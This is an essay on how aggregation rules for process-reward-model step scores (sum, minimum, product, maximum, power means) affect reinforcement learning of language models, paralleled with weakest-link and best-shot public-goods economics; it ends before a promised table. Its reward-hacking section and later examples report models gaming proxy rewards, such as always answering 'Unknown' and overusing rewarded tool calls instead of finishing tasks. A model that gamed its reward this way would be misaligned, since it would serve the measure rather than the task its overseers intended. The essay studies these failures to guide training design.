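# Minimum, maximum, sum or product: how the rule for combining step scores shapes what a trained model learns

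## How step scores become a training reward

Language models solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps and then an answer. A verifier, which may be a second model or an ordinary program, can score each step. Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it make attempts and rewarding the better ones, so it needs a rule for combining the step scores into a reward. This aggregation rule may add, average or multiply the scores, or keep only the lowest, highest or last. The choice matters because different rules give the highest reward to different attempts, and training moves the model toward the attempts with the highest reward.

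### Policies, trajectories and steps

The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next output based on the prompt and the text so far. A trajectory is one complete attempt at a task, made up of a sequence of steps. In a mathematics solution, a step is usually a line or paragraph of working. For a model that uses software tools, it may be a single tool call.

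Step boundaries are a convention. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, split solutions at blank lines; other options are sentence ends and explicit tags. In each case the policy writes the boundary markers, so it can split or merge steps without changing the mathematics.

A process reward model (PRM) is trained to score each step. It takes the problem, the steps already written and the step being scored, and outputs one number, the step score. An outcome reward model scores only the attempt as a whole. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) describes the same contrast in training, where process supervision rewards each correct step and outcome supervision rewards a correct final answer. A verifiable reward needs no learned scorer, because it comes from checking the final answer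 against a known correct one or from running a program against its tests.

### Raising the probability of better attempts

Most of this training rests on an idea called the policy gradient. The policy samples an attempt y at a prompt x, and the attempt earns a reward R. The training program compares R with a baseline b, an estimate of what the policy usually earns on that prompt. If R is above b, the program adjusts the model's parameters so that every token of the attempt (a word or a fragment of one) becomes more probable in its context. If R is below b, the tokens become less probable. The update direction is the average, over sampled attempts, of

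(R − b) × Σ ∇ log π(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

where π is the policy, the sum runs over the tokens of the attempt, and each ∇ log π term is the direction in which the parameters must move to raise that token's probability fastest. The difference R − b is the advantage. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey, give this formula under the name REINFORCE and note that its estimates are noisy. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average direction of the update alone and cuts the noise.

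Later methods differ largely in where the baseline comes from. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a separate network, the value model, to predict it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to DeepSeek's work on mathematical reasoning, does without that network. It samples a group of attempts at the same prompt and uses the group as its own yardstick:

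advantage of attempt i = (reward of attempt i − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If one of four attempts earns 1 and the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has −0.58. If two of the four had succeeded, each success would have had an advantage of only +1. GRPO also limits how much one update can gain from shifting a token's probability, and penalises drift from a fixed reference copy of the model.

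*VeriGate* (2026) describes two weaknesses of this arrangement when only the final answer is rewarded. All steps in an attempt share one advantage, so when a mistake ruins the result, training also makes the correct steps before it less likely. When every attempt in the group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Step scores could help with both. For example, if eight attempts all fail, a verifier's scores may still distinguish an attempt that went wrong in its last line from one that went wrong in its first.

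### What a step score measures

PRMs can estimate different things. A correctness score estimates whether a step is right, while a success-forecast score estimates the chance of reaching a correct final answer from that point. The two often move together, but a correct step that leads into a dead end lowers the forecast. An arithmetic slip that the policy usually catches two lines later is an error, but it barely changes the forecast.

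The labeling method determines whether a scorer learns to judge if a step is correct or to forecast if the solution will reach the correct answer. Human annotators produce correctness labels by marking each line of a solution as right or wrong, as in PRM800K, the dataset from OpenAI's 2023 work. Human annotation is expensive, and the usual automatic substitute is Monte Carlo completion, in which a model finishes the solution several times from the step in question and the label is based on how many of the endings reach the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues ran eight completions per step. Their soft label is the fraction that succeeded, while their hard label counts a step as correct if even one did. Both labels are forecasts, and they depend on the model that finishes the solution, because a strong model may recover from a wrong step and a weak one may make mistakes after a right one.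 A cheaper way to get correctness labels is to ask a large language model to judge each step as an annotator would.

The same team trained scorers on all three kinds of label and tested them on two tasks. The first, ProcessBench, was to find the earliest wrong step in a solution. Its F1 score, out of 100, combines catching errors with passing error-free solutions. The second was to choose one of eight attempts at each problem, measured by how often the chosen attempt had the right answer.

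| Source of labels | Training examples | Finding the first error (F1) | Choosing among eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| A model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Monte Carlo completion | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The order reverses between the two tasks. I am cautious about the last column, where the gaps are small and a plain majority vote over the eight answers reached 66.2%, better than any of the scorers. The human labels also covered a different set of solutions. But the judge and the Monte Carlo completions labelled the same solutions, and their order also reverses. I would expect roughly this result if choosing the attempt with the right answer requires forecasting and finding the faulty line does not.

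### Seven rules and one example

Suppose a verifier gives the five steps of an attempt the scores 0.95, 0.90, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95. The third step looks bad and the rest look fine.

| Rule | How it combines the scores | Result | Result if step 3 rises to 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | adds them | 4.00 | 4.10 |
| Mean | divides the sum by the number of steps | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Product | multiplies them | 0.22 | 0.29 |
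| Geometric mean | takes the fifth root of the product (the nth root for n steps) | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Minimum | keeps the lowest | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Maximum | keeps the highest | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Last score | keeps the final one | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The right-hand column gives the approximate marginal reward of the third step, which is how much the combined reward rises when that step's score rises slightly. The combined reward rises by the same amount under the minimum but not at all under the maximum or the last score, so those two rules give a policy no additional reward for fixing the step. The product and the geometric mean require non-negative scores, so they can't be used with a verifier that gives −1 for a wrong step unless someone rescales its scores first.

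The best summary depends on what the scores mean. If they are correctness scores, each the probability that a step is right given that the earlier ones are, their product is the probability that the entire chain is right, about 22%. If they are success forecasts, the 0.30 means that success looked unlikely at that step, though the attempt later recovered. The final 0.95 is then the most recent estimate of success, and multiplying it by older estimates makes little sense.

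### Three places where a rule acts

The simplest use of an aggregation rule is best-of-N selection, which samples N attempts, combines each one's step scores, and keeps the attempt with the highest result. No training takes place. Only the ranking matters, and different rules can rank the attempts differently. For example, the sum, the mean, the maximum and the last score all rank the attempt above higher than one whose five steps all score 0.75. The minimum ranks the second attempt higher (0.75 against 0.30), as does the product (0.24 against 0.22). *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes the minimum as the typical choice for selection, whereas Zhang and colleagues multiply the step scores, and both cite the same 2023 OpenAI paper as precedent.

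A rule can also give a whole trajectory one reward for training, in which case the distances between attempts matter as well as their order. Suppose a group has three five-step attempts, whose steps all score 0.9 in the first, 0.8 in the second and 0.5 in the third. The product and the geometric mean rank these attempts identically, so the two rules are interchangeable for selection. Under GRPO, however, the middle attempt has an advantage of about +0.39 with the geometric mean and only +0.05 with the product, so training with the product barely reinforces a fairly good attempt. The sum and the mean produce identical advantages when all attempts in the group have the same number of steps, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference in scale, but their advantages differ when the attempts vary in length.

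The remaining use of the rule is the least visible, because it is inside the learning algorithm. Each step receives its own return, defined by the rule, instead of the whole trajectory receiving one reward. This is a form of credit assignment, which means deciding how much of the reward each step's probability update receives. The default rule is addition. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, write the standard objective as maximising the expected sum of the step scores, with each score given at the step's last token. A step's return is then its own score plus the scores of all the steps after it (many algorithms also discount later scores, which I leave out here). For the five-step example, the returns are 4.00, 3.05, 2.15, 1.85 and 0.95. The faulty third step has a larger return than either of the good steps that follow it, because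 its return includes their scores.

A baseline removes part of this oddity. The version of GRPO for step scores subtracts the average of all step scores in the group from each score and divides by their standard deviation. Each step's advantage is then the sum of these results over the steps that follow, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains. If the group's step scores average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and each step's own score is included in its sum, the advantages of the five steps are 0, −0.6, −1.0, +1.0 and +0.6. The faulty step now loses the most probability. The sound second step also loses some, because the fault comes after it. Cheng and colleagues use a minimum instead of a sum to define the return.

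Success in selection is therefore weak evidence of success in training. A selector chooses among N samples from a fixed model, so a quirk in the scorer does harm only if one of those samples triggers it. Training repeats the comparison thousands of times, and after each round the policy produces more of whatever scored well. Pan and colleagues point out that the policy then starts to produce kinds of text that the scorer never saw in its own training, so the scorer has to extrapolate. Researchers also often change the combining rule between selection and training without mentioning it. They judge a scorer by how well the minimum of its step scores picks solutions, then use the same scorer in a training algorithm that sums the scores, which Cheng and colleagues call a mismatch between test-time and training-time objectives.

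### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while the true objective gets worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the idea exact. Write J₁(π) for the reward that a policy π earns on average under one reward function, and J₂(π) for what it earns under another. The two functions are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

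J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If J₁ is the measured reward (the proxy) and J₂ the true one, moving from π to π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true one. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable even though it omits the kitchen, as long as the robot only chooses which rooms to clean. In that case, no set of rooms scores higher than another under the proxy but lower under the true reward.

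Such safe cases exist only when the set of policies is restricted. Skalse and colleagues prove that once every randomised policy is allowed, two reward functions are always hackable unless one of them is constant or both rank all policies in the same order. The proof assumes rewards that add up over time, but the result also applies to the minimum and the product. A language model's state includes everything it has written so far, so a designer can give any combined score as a reward at the last token, and the total is then a sum with a single non-zero term. Therefore, no aggregation rule makes an imperfect scorer safe against every possible policy. Rules can still differ in which hacks they allow and how easily training finds them, but the theorem does not cover these differences. It concerns only whether a bad pair of policies exists, and an ordinary training run may never come near one.

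### Process rewards in training today

The survey by Liu and colleagues lists 23 published methods that use step scores in reinforcement learning, for tasks including mathematics, program code, database queries, tool use and search agents. Six of them mix step scores with a reward for the outcome. Whether step scores are worth the extra work is less settled. In selection, PRMs usually beat outcome reward models. The survey cites OpenAI's 2023 result on MATH, a set of competition problems, where the step scorer's choices were right 78.2% of the time and the outcome scorer's 72.4%. In reinforcement learning, the survey cites studies on both sides. It also cites a theoretical argument by Jia and colleagues that outcome rewards can be as statistically efficient as step rewards, provided the training attempts cover the possibilities well enough.

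The DeepSeek-R1 paper, which describes a reasoning model trained mostly by reinforcement learning, lists PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, it is hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to decide whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labeling does not scale. Third, the paper argues that a learned scorer inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that retraining it takes extra resources and complicates the whole training process. The paper grants that a PRM is good at reranking finished attempts and guiding a search, but judges the benefit small compared with the extra computation in large-scale training. It also says that this failure does not show that PRMs cannot work.

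In November 2025, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) reported a more sweeping negative result in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*. Their models had to solve chains of price equations or logical implications, and to recognise the half of the problems that had no solution. On the price problems, GRPO with outcome rewards taught all three models to answer "Unknown" every time, which is right for exactly half of the set. Step scores ought to help with this sort of failure. The team tried cutting steps at sentence ends, line breaks and tags, and tried both separating step rewards from the answer reward and blending the two. They took scores from a model judge, from matching intermediate values and from measures of the policy's uncertainty. None of these attempts gave a useful signal. The models were small, at most about three billion parameters, and the paper describes these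 trials only in a short appendix without figures, so we can't tell whether the scores, the step boundaries or the way of combining them was at fault.

Cheng and colleagues attribute reward hacking with PRMs mainly to the common practice of summing step scores into returns. In their experiments, training with the sum collapsed almost at once, while training with the minimum performed about as well as training with verifiable rewards. If they are right, some of the earlier failures may have been due more to the summing than to the step scores themselves.

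## Weakest-link and best-shot public goods

Economists compared the sum, the minimum and the maximum long before anyone scored the steps of a language model's work. They were combining the contributions of separate people, each paying toward something they all use, so their results need some adapting before they apply to a single trained policy.

A public good is something that everyone in a group can use, whether or not they helped pay for it, and one person's use leaves no less of it for the others. Flood defences are a standard example. Because people benefit without paying, each has a reason to let others pay, which economists call free riding. If enough people free ride, the group ends up with less of the good than its members would together have been willing to pay for.

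*Weak links, good shots and other public good games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2007) describes the standard model of public goods, in which the amount of the good is the sum of what people give. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer argued that the sum is only one of many possible rules. He used the term "social composition function" for the rule that turns individual contributions into the amount available to the group.

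His example of the minimum is Anarchia, a low-lying island where each citizen decides how strong a dike to build on their own land. The sea comes in at the weakest dike and floods the whole island, so under this weakest-link rule the island's protection equals the smallest contribution. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts. This rule fits cases where the community needs a single success and anyone's effort might achieve it. For example, if several laboratories look for a vaccine and everyone can use the best one, the second-best adds nothing.

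In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian uses a city's walls to show that the same object can fall under any of the three rules. If a wall's strength depends on all the work the builders put into it, the rule is the sum. If attackers climb over at the lowest point, the rule is the minimum. If the city has several walls, one inside another, and only the highest matters, the rule is the maximum.

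Hirshleifer concluded that the shortfall in public goods is much milder under the weakest-link rule than under the sum, and worse under the best-shot rule. He used this to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters. When a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty, the situation is close to a weakest-link one, so nobody can count on others to make up for their own neglect.

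### Two people under three rules

Suppose that Ann and Ben share a public good. An amount X is worth 12X − X² to each of them, and each pays 4 per unit contributed. If Ann gives a and Ben gives b, their payoffs are

Ann: 12X − X² − 4a

Ben: 12X − X² − 4b

Each person's marginal benefit from X is 12 − 2X, which falls from 12 when X is 0 to zero when X is 6. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of contributions from which neither person can gain by changing only their own. The efficient outcome maximizes the sum of the two payoffs.

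Under the sum, X = a + b. Ann gives until more X is worth no more to her than it costs, which happens when 12 − 2X = 4, at X = 4. Ben's calculation is identical, so the equilibrium total is 4, however they split it. The efficient total counts both people's benefits, so 2(12 − 2X) = 4, which gives X = 5. The fifth unit costs 4 and would be worth 3 to each of them, so neither will buy it alone, even though it would be worth 6 to them together.

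Under the minimum, Ann gets nothing for giving more than Ben. Her best reply is to match his contribution up to 4, where her marginal benefit, 12 − 2X, equals her cost of 4 per unit. The same is true for Ben, so every common level from 0 to 4 is an equilibrium. Raising X by one unit takes a unit from each person and so costs 8 in total. The efficient level therefore satisfies 2(12 − 2X) = 8, which gives X = 4, the highest of the equilibria. At a common level X, each person's payoff is 8X − X², which is 0, 7, 12, 15 and 16 for the levels 0 to 4. Both would rather be at 4 than at 1, but if they are at 1 and Ann alone gives a second unit, she pays 4 and X does not change.

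Under the maximum, Ann's best choice is either to give nothing and use whatever Ben provides, or to give 4 and ignore him, for a payoff of 48 − 16 − 16 = 16. Giving nothing is better if 12b − b² is above 16, which requires Ben to give more than about 1.53. So there are two equilibria (leaving aside those in which people choose at random), and in each, one person gives 4 and the other gives nothing. The efficient arrangement also has a single contributor, but that person gives 5, because the condition is again 2(12 − 2X) = 4.

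| Rule | Equilibrium level of X | Efficient level | Combined payoff in equilibrium | Combined payoff at the efficient level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4 | 5 | 48 | 50 |
| Minimum | anything from 0 to 4 | 4 | 0 to 32 | 32 |
| Maximum | 4, from one person | 5, from one person | 48 | 50 |

Under the sum and the maximum, contributions stop too early because of free riding: a contributor pays the full cost of an extra unit but receives only half of its benefit. Discussion would not solve this for Ann and Ben, since each would still gain by giving less than the efficient plan requires. Under the minimum they have no such conflict, because 4 is the best level for both and neither wants to depart from it once the other is there. They can still suffer coordination failure, in which each gives little because they expect the other to do the same. In this example coordination failure can do far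 more damage, since the pair loses 2 out of 50 to free riding but can lose all 32 to coordination failure.

The maximum also creates a coordination problem, over who should contribute. If Ann and Ben each count on the other to give, both end up with nothing. If each gives 4 to be safe, the second contribution doesn't increase the good, and their combined payoff drops from 48 to 32.

The table shows the same shortfall for the sum and the maximum because every unit costs the same. Hirshleifer's claim that the best-shot rule makes the shortfall worse holds if a person who gives x pays x² instead, so that each further unit costs more than the last. The equilibrium level under the sum is then 4, a sixth below the efficient 4.8, while under the maximum it is 3, a quarter below the efficient 4. Under the minimum, the highest equilibrium is 3, which is also the efficient level.

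The effect of group size also depends on the rule. Suppose the cost is again a constant 4 and each of n people receives the benefit 12X − X². Under the sum, the equilibrium total stays at 4 for any n, but the efficient total is 6 − 2/n, which rises with n because more people benefit from each unit. Under the minimum, the highest equilibrium and the efficient level both stay at 4. Varian proves that the same pattern holds in general for identical contributors.

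### Unequal contributors

The highest weakest-link equilibrium equals the efficient level only when Ann and Ben are alike. Suppose Ben's cost rises to 8 per unit while Ann's stays at 4. Ben now wants no more than X = 2, so the equilibria run from 0 to 2. The efficient level is 3, where the combined marginal benefit, 2(12 − 2X), equals the combined cost of 12. Moving from 2 to 3 would raise Ann's payoff from 12 to 15 and lower Ben's from 4 to 3. Ann could compensate Ben and still be better off, but without a payment Ben will not go above 2.

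*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a three-page correction, redraws a diagram of the weakest-link case that was wrong in Hirshleifer's 1983 article. The diagram shows one person's contribution along each axis, with curves joining the combinations that a person likes equally well. Where Ann gives less than Ben, a change in Ben's contribution makes no difference to her, so her curves there must be straight lines, but the original showed them bent. The correction does not change the argument. The equilibrium is still at the top of the range that both people will accept, and beyond that point one of them can gain only at the other's expense.

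Varian works out the unequal case for a computer system whose reliability depends on the efforts of several programmers and administrators. The system works with probability P(F), where F is the sum, minimum or maximum of their efforts. Person i gains vᵢ if it works and pays cᵢ per unit of effort, so the expected payoff is

P(F) × vᵢ − cᵢ × (effort of person i)

Under the sum, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, vᵢ/cᵢ, does all the work and everyone else free rides. This may be inefficient, because the person with the lowest cost should do the work, and someone with a higher cost may have the highest ratio because they care more about the result. Under the minimum, reliability depends on the person with the lowest ratio, because nobody has a reason to do more than that person will.

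Suppose everyone on a team values the system equally, but how burdensome they find effort varies at random. A larger team is likely to include both someone who finds effort less burdensome and someone who finds it more burdensome than anyone on a smaller team. These results therefore imply that adding people makes a system more reliable if it depends on total effort and less reliable if it depends on the weakest link.

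Cornes and Hartley show that the best-shot rule has one equilibrium for each person who, acting alone, would provide enough to keep everyone else from contributing. The example with costs of 4 and 8 has two equilibria. In the first, Ann gives 4 and Ben gives nothing. In the second, Ben gives 2, the amount he prefers if he has to provide the good alone, and Ann gives nothing. Ann's payoff from relying on Ben is 20, compared with 16 if she gives 4 herself, and Ben does best by giving 2 when Ann gives nothing. The second equilibrium relies on the higher-cost contributor and provides half as much of the good, and the combined payoff is 24 instead of 48. Varian overlooks this equilibrium when he treats the best-shot case as equivalent to the sum, with the person who has the highest benefit-cost ratio as the only contributor.

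They also describe a case in which giving money away makes the giver better off. Two people each have an income of 8, and each person's payoff is what they have left multiplied by the largest contribution. In one equilibrium, the first person contributes 4 and gets 4 × 4 = 16, while the second contributes nothing and gets 8 × 4 = 32. If the first person transfers 4 units of income to the second before they play, their incomes become 4 and 12, and in the only equilibrium the richer person contributes 6. The payoffs are then 4 × 6 = 24 and 6 × 6 = 36, so both people are better off than before.

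The right penalty also depends on the rule. Varian finds that under the sum, the person with the lowest cost of effort will make the efficient effort if they must pay for the losses that a failure causes to others. If the payment goes to the other person as compensation, that person loses all reason to make an effort. This does no harm under the sum, because the efficient plan requires no effort from them. Under the minimum it would ruin the system, which needs effort from everybody. A negligence rule works there instead. A court sets a standard of care, and only a person who falls short of it has to pay. If the standard is set at the efficient level, both people meeting it is an equilibrium. Other equilibria remain, but with a standard each person at least knows what to expect of the other.

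### Taking turns

So far Ann and Ben have chosen at the same time. If Ann goes first and Ben sees her choice, only the best of the equilibria under the minimum remains. With both costs back at 4, Ann knows that Ben will match anything up to 4. Her payoff from giving a is then 8a − a², which is highest at a = 4, so she gives 4 and Ben does too. Varian notes that Hirshleifer used this argument in 1983 to justify treating the highest equilibrium as the reasonable one to expect.

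Taking turns does not reduce free riding and can make it worse. Under the sum, if Ann goes first, she can give nothing and leave Ben to provide all 4 units. If Ben's cost is 8, he will provide only 2, but Ann still prefers this because it gives her 20, whereas providing 4 units herself would give her 16. The total is then 2, down from 4 when they choose simultaneously. If Ben goes first, he gives nothing and Ann provides 4. Varian therefore advises anyone who wants a reliable system to let the person with the lower benefit-cost ratio move first.

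### What people do in the laboratory

Real groups free ride far less than the traditional theory predicts. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) suggested that one reason might be that the amount of a public good is not always the sum of individual contributions. They had people play under the sum, weakest-link and best-shot rules, and expected free riding to be least common under the weakest-link rule and most common under the best-shot rule. When players moved in turn, the results strongly confirmed the theory for every rule. When players made sealed bids, without knowing each other's choices, they moved only part of the way towards the predicted outcomes.

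*What Makes an Allocation Fair?* (Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund, 2002) compared the best-shot game from that work with two versions of the sum. Its 126 subjects played in pairs for 14 rounds, and no one met the same partner more than twice. Each unit cost 10 cents. Acting alone, one player in each pair would have bought 9 units and the other 8. In the games where players took turns, the player who would have bought 9 went first and could give nothing, leaving the other to pay.

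| Game | Predicted contributions | Average amount provided, all rounds | Pairs exactly at the prediction, last five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, both choose at once | 9 and 0 | 8.55 | 1% |
| Sum, in turn | 0 and 8 | 7.15 | 17% |
| Maximum, in turn | 0 and 8 | 6.86 | 61% |

The amounts provided were fairly close to the predictions in all three games, but the division of the work was not. Under the sum, people shared the work much more evenly than the theory predicts, and when they chose at the same time, the two players' average contributions were almost identical. Under the maximum, 16 of the 21 first movers gave less than one unit on average in the last five rounds, and ten of them gave nothing.

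Andreoni and colleagues attribute the difference to fairness. Under the sum, a first mover who gives a few units makes the outcome more equal and reduces the other's burden. Under the maximum, those units add nothing once the partner gives more, so the two have no sensible way to share. Pairs under the sum divided the burden fairly, but this did not eliminate free riding. The efficient total in those games was 17 units, and the pairs provided on average about half of that or less.

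The best-known experiment on the minimum came out a year after Harrison and Hirshleifer's and looks much less encouraging. In work by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, groups of 14 to 16 students each chose an effort from 1 to 7, all at once and without talking. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, gives the payoff in dollars for each round:

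0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned $0.10. Any effort level was an equilibrium if everyone chose it, and everyone did best at 7.

Efforts varied widely in the first round, but within ten rounds 72% of the students were choosing the lowest effort. The experimenters then made effort free, which removed the risk in choosing 7, and 84% of the students chose it immediately. By the fifth round 96% did, so the students had clearly understood the game. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84% were choosing the lowest effort within five rounds.

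Some of the same students then played in pairs with the original payoffs. Among those who kept the same partner, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds, even though they had just watched large groups fail twice. Among those who changed partners every round, effort showed no clear trend.

The payoffs show why group size matters so much. Suppose a student thinks each of the others will choose either 1 or 7. Choosing 7 instead of 1 gains 60 cents if all the others choose 7 and loses 60 cents if any does not, so it pays only if the chance that they all choose 7 is above 50%. With one partner, the student has to be more than 50% sure of that person. With 15 others who choose independently, the student has to be about 95.5% sure of each. Few people are that sure of 15 strangers, and each knows the others have the same doubt.

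Crawford explains this in evolutionary terms, using a simplified game in which players choose low or high effort and gradually switch to whichever has been earning more. If they meet in random pairs, high effort survives as long as more than half of the population chooses it. If the whole population plays together and payoffs depend on the lowest effort anyone chooses, high effort by everyone is still an efficient equilibrium, but a single player who switches to low effort makes low effort the better choice for everybody, and the population moves away from that equilibrium.

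A companion experiment by the same team, which Crawford also describes, suggests that the minimum rule itself largely causes the slide to the bottom. The payoff depended on the median effort and on how close each player was to it, with groups of 9 and in some cases 27. One player who chooses a low effort can pull down a minimum but can hardly move the median of nine. The groups nearly always settled within five to ten rounds at whatever median they had started with, rather than sliding to the bottom.

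Harrison and Hirshleifer's success under the weakest-link rule is compatible with the collapse that van Huyck and colleagues found. In the sequential game, the second player sees the first player's contribution and can match it without risk, and the first player can count on this. The students in van Huyck and colleagues' experiment chose simultaneously, so they had to guess what the others would do. Harrison and Hirshleifer's own sealed-bid game was only partly successful, which supports this explanation. Group size explains much of the remaining difference, since fixed pairs recovered even though they also chose simultaneously. But the pairs with changing partners show that small size was not enough by itself. A student with a fixed partner can choose a high effort in the hope that the partner will follow in the next round, whereas a student with a new partner every round can't influence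 the next partner this way.

### Between the sum and the extremes

Few real cases fit the minimum or the maximum exactly. A low stretch of dike may flood one field before it floods the island, and a second vaccine is useful if the best one runs short. Hirshleifer suggested describing such cases by ranking the contributions from smallest to largest and adding them with weights that decrease as the contributions get larger. Equal weights of 1 give the sum, and a weight of 1 on the smallest with 0 on the rest gives the minimum. With weights of 1 and 0.5, contributions of 2 and 4 total 4, between the minimum of 2 and the sum of 6.

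Richard Cornes proposed a more general treatment in 1993, and Cornes and Hartley developed it using a formula with a single adjustable number, ρ:

X = (x₁^ρ + x₂^ρ + … + xₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Setting ρ = 1 gives the sum. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, the formula approaches the minimum, and as ρ rises towards infinity, it approaches the maximum. If the terms have weights that add up to 1, the formula approaches a weighted geometric mean as ρ approaches zero, so multiplication belongs to the same family. Economists call the cases with ρ below 1 weaker-link and those with ρ above 1 better-shot.

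A small increase in one contribution xᵢ raises X by (xᵢ/X)^(ρ−1) per unit. For the earlier contributions of 2 and 4, with ρ = −1, this rate is about 0.44 for the smaller and 0.11 for the larger. With ρ = 2, it is about 0.45 for the smaller and 0.89 for the larger. Under a weaker-link rule, raising the smallest contribution therefore increases X the most, but raising the others still increases it, which is not the case under the strict minimum.

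Smoothing the minimum in this way also removes the wide range of equilibria. Cornes and Hartley prove that, under fairly standard assumptions about what people want, a weaker-link good has exactly one equilibrium. As ρ falls and the formula approaches the minimum, this equilibrium does not approach the best of the weakest-link equilibria. When n people give equal amounts and ρ is very low, a person who gives one more unit raises X by only about 1/n of a unit, because the others have not raised their contributions.

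For Ann and Ben, with costs of 4, the fraction is one half. Each stops contributing when half of the marginal benefit, (12 − 2X)/2, falls to 4, at X = 2. This is the limit of the only equilibrium in which anyone contributes, and it is well short of the 4 that would be best for both. The shortfall is greater in larger groups. If each person has an income of 12 and a payoff equal to their remaining income multiplied by X, the best weakest-link equilibrium is 6 for a group of any size, while the limit of the smoothed version is 4 for two people and about 1.1 for ten.

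This gives a second reason, besides the fear of a timid partner, to doubt that groups will find the best equilibrium under the minimum. Cornes and Hartley remark that experiments have not supported Hirshleifer's choice of that equilibrium. The mechanism differs from the one in the students' game, where the rule was a strict minimum and expectations drove efforts down. In the smoothed version, each person knows exactly what the others will give and still contributes too little, so ordinary free riding returns.

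Better-shot cases usually have several equilibria, which differ in who contributes. Cornes and Hartley analyse these for payoffs of the same multiplied form. Once ρ is high enough, if a set of people can be the contributors in an equilibrium, so can any smaller group drawn from it, and the smaller group provides more of the good. Everyone outside the smaller group prefers this, because they contribute nothing and have more of the good to use. When ρ is higher still, though finite, every equilibrium has a single contributor, and apart from exact ties the equilibria are the same as under the strict maximum. All but one person can therefore stop contributing even under a rule that still gives smaller contributions some weight.

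## From many contributors to one trained model

Hirshleifer's rules describe groups of people, and a model that writes five steps is not a group. The case for applying his results to it anyway has four premises:

- The steps of an attempt resemble contributors, because one rule combines what each of them supplies.
- Improving a step has a cost in tokens, training signal or the model's limited capacity.
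- The aggregation rule sets the marginal reward of each step.
- Training improves the steps whose marginal reward is high relative to their cost, and does little for the rest.

The rule matters even when there is a single decision-maker. In *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept the reward for every step fixed and changed only the rule for combining them. In a toy environment with three possible routes, different rules favoured different routes. They also showed that standard learning algorithms can handle many rules besides the sum. For example, the minimum of a sequence is the smaller of its first reward and the minimum of the rest, so an algorithm can compute it one step at a time, as it does a sum.

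### How far steps resemble contributors

In a public-goods game, a player decides how much to give but not how many people are in the group. A policy decides both what each step contributes and how many steps there are, because it writes the step boundaries. It can add a step, leave one out or merge two. The economic models in the previous section have no equivalent of these moves, so predictions about them have to come from the arithmetic of each rule.

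Steps also depend on one another in a way that dikes do not. A wrong value in the second line of a calculation can make every later line wrong, whereas a low dike on Ben's land doesn't make Ann's any harder to build. The resemblance is closest when each score judges whether a step is correct given the earlier ones. Success forecasts fit less well because a late forecast already reflects the quality of the earlier steps.

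### What a better step costs

The most visible problem is that a model can use up its budget of tokens or tool calls. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes training a model to edit video with software tools, using an outcome reward and step scores with a fixed weight. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. Late in training, the model kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before committing to a final result. According to the paper, the model may have overused the rewarded behaviours until they used up its interaction budget. Lowering the weight on the step scores to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem.

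Training penalizes the model for drifting from the reference model, so a change that improves one step leaves less room for changes that could improve another.

Improving one step can make it harder or easier to improve another. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains that economists call two tasks substitutes if effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and complements if it lowers that cost. Steps that share a token budget are substitutes. But steps can also be complements, because they all come from the same parameters. A model that gets better at algebra in its second line will probably be better at it in its fourth. Training is therefore most likely to neglect a hard step when that step needs a skill the other steps don't use.

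### Marginal reward from the minimum to the maximum

A single formula covers most of the rules. For n steps with positive scores s₁ to sₙ, the power mean is

M_p = ((1/n) Σ sᵢ^p)^(1/p)

and differentiating it gives

marginal reward of step i = (1/n) × (sᵢ/M_p)^(p−1)

This is Cornes and Hartley's formula with an added division by n, so that five scores of 0.8 combine to 0.8 instead of a number that depends on how many scores there are. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) uses the same family to combine probability distributions and interprets p as a measure of optimism.

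As with public goods, the marginal reward is largest for the weakest steps when p is below 1 and for the strongest steps when p is above 1. The table applies the formula to the earlier attempt with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95.

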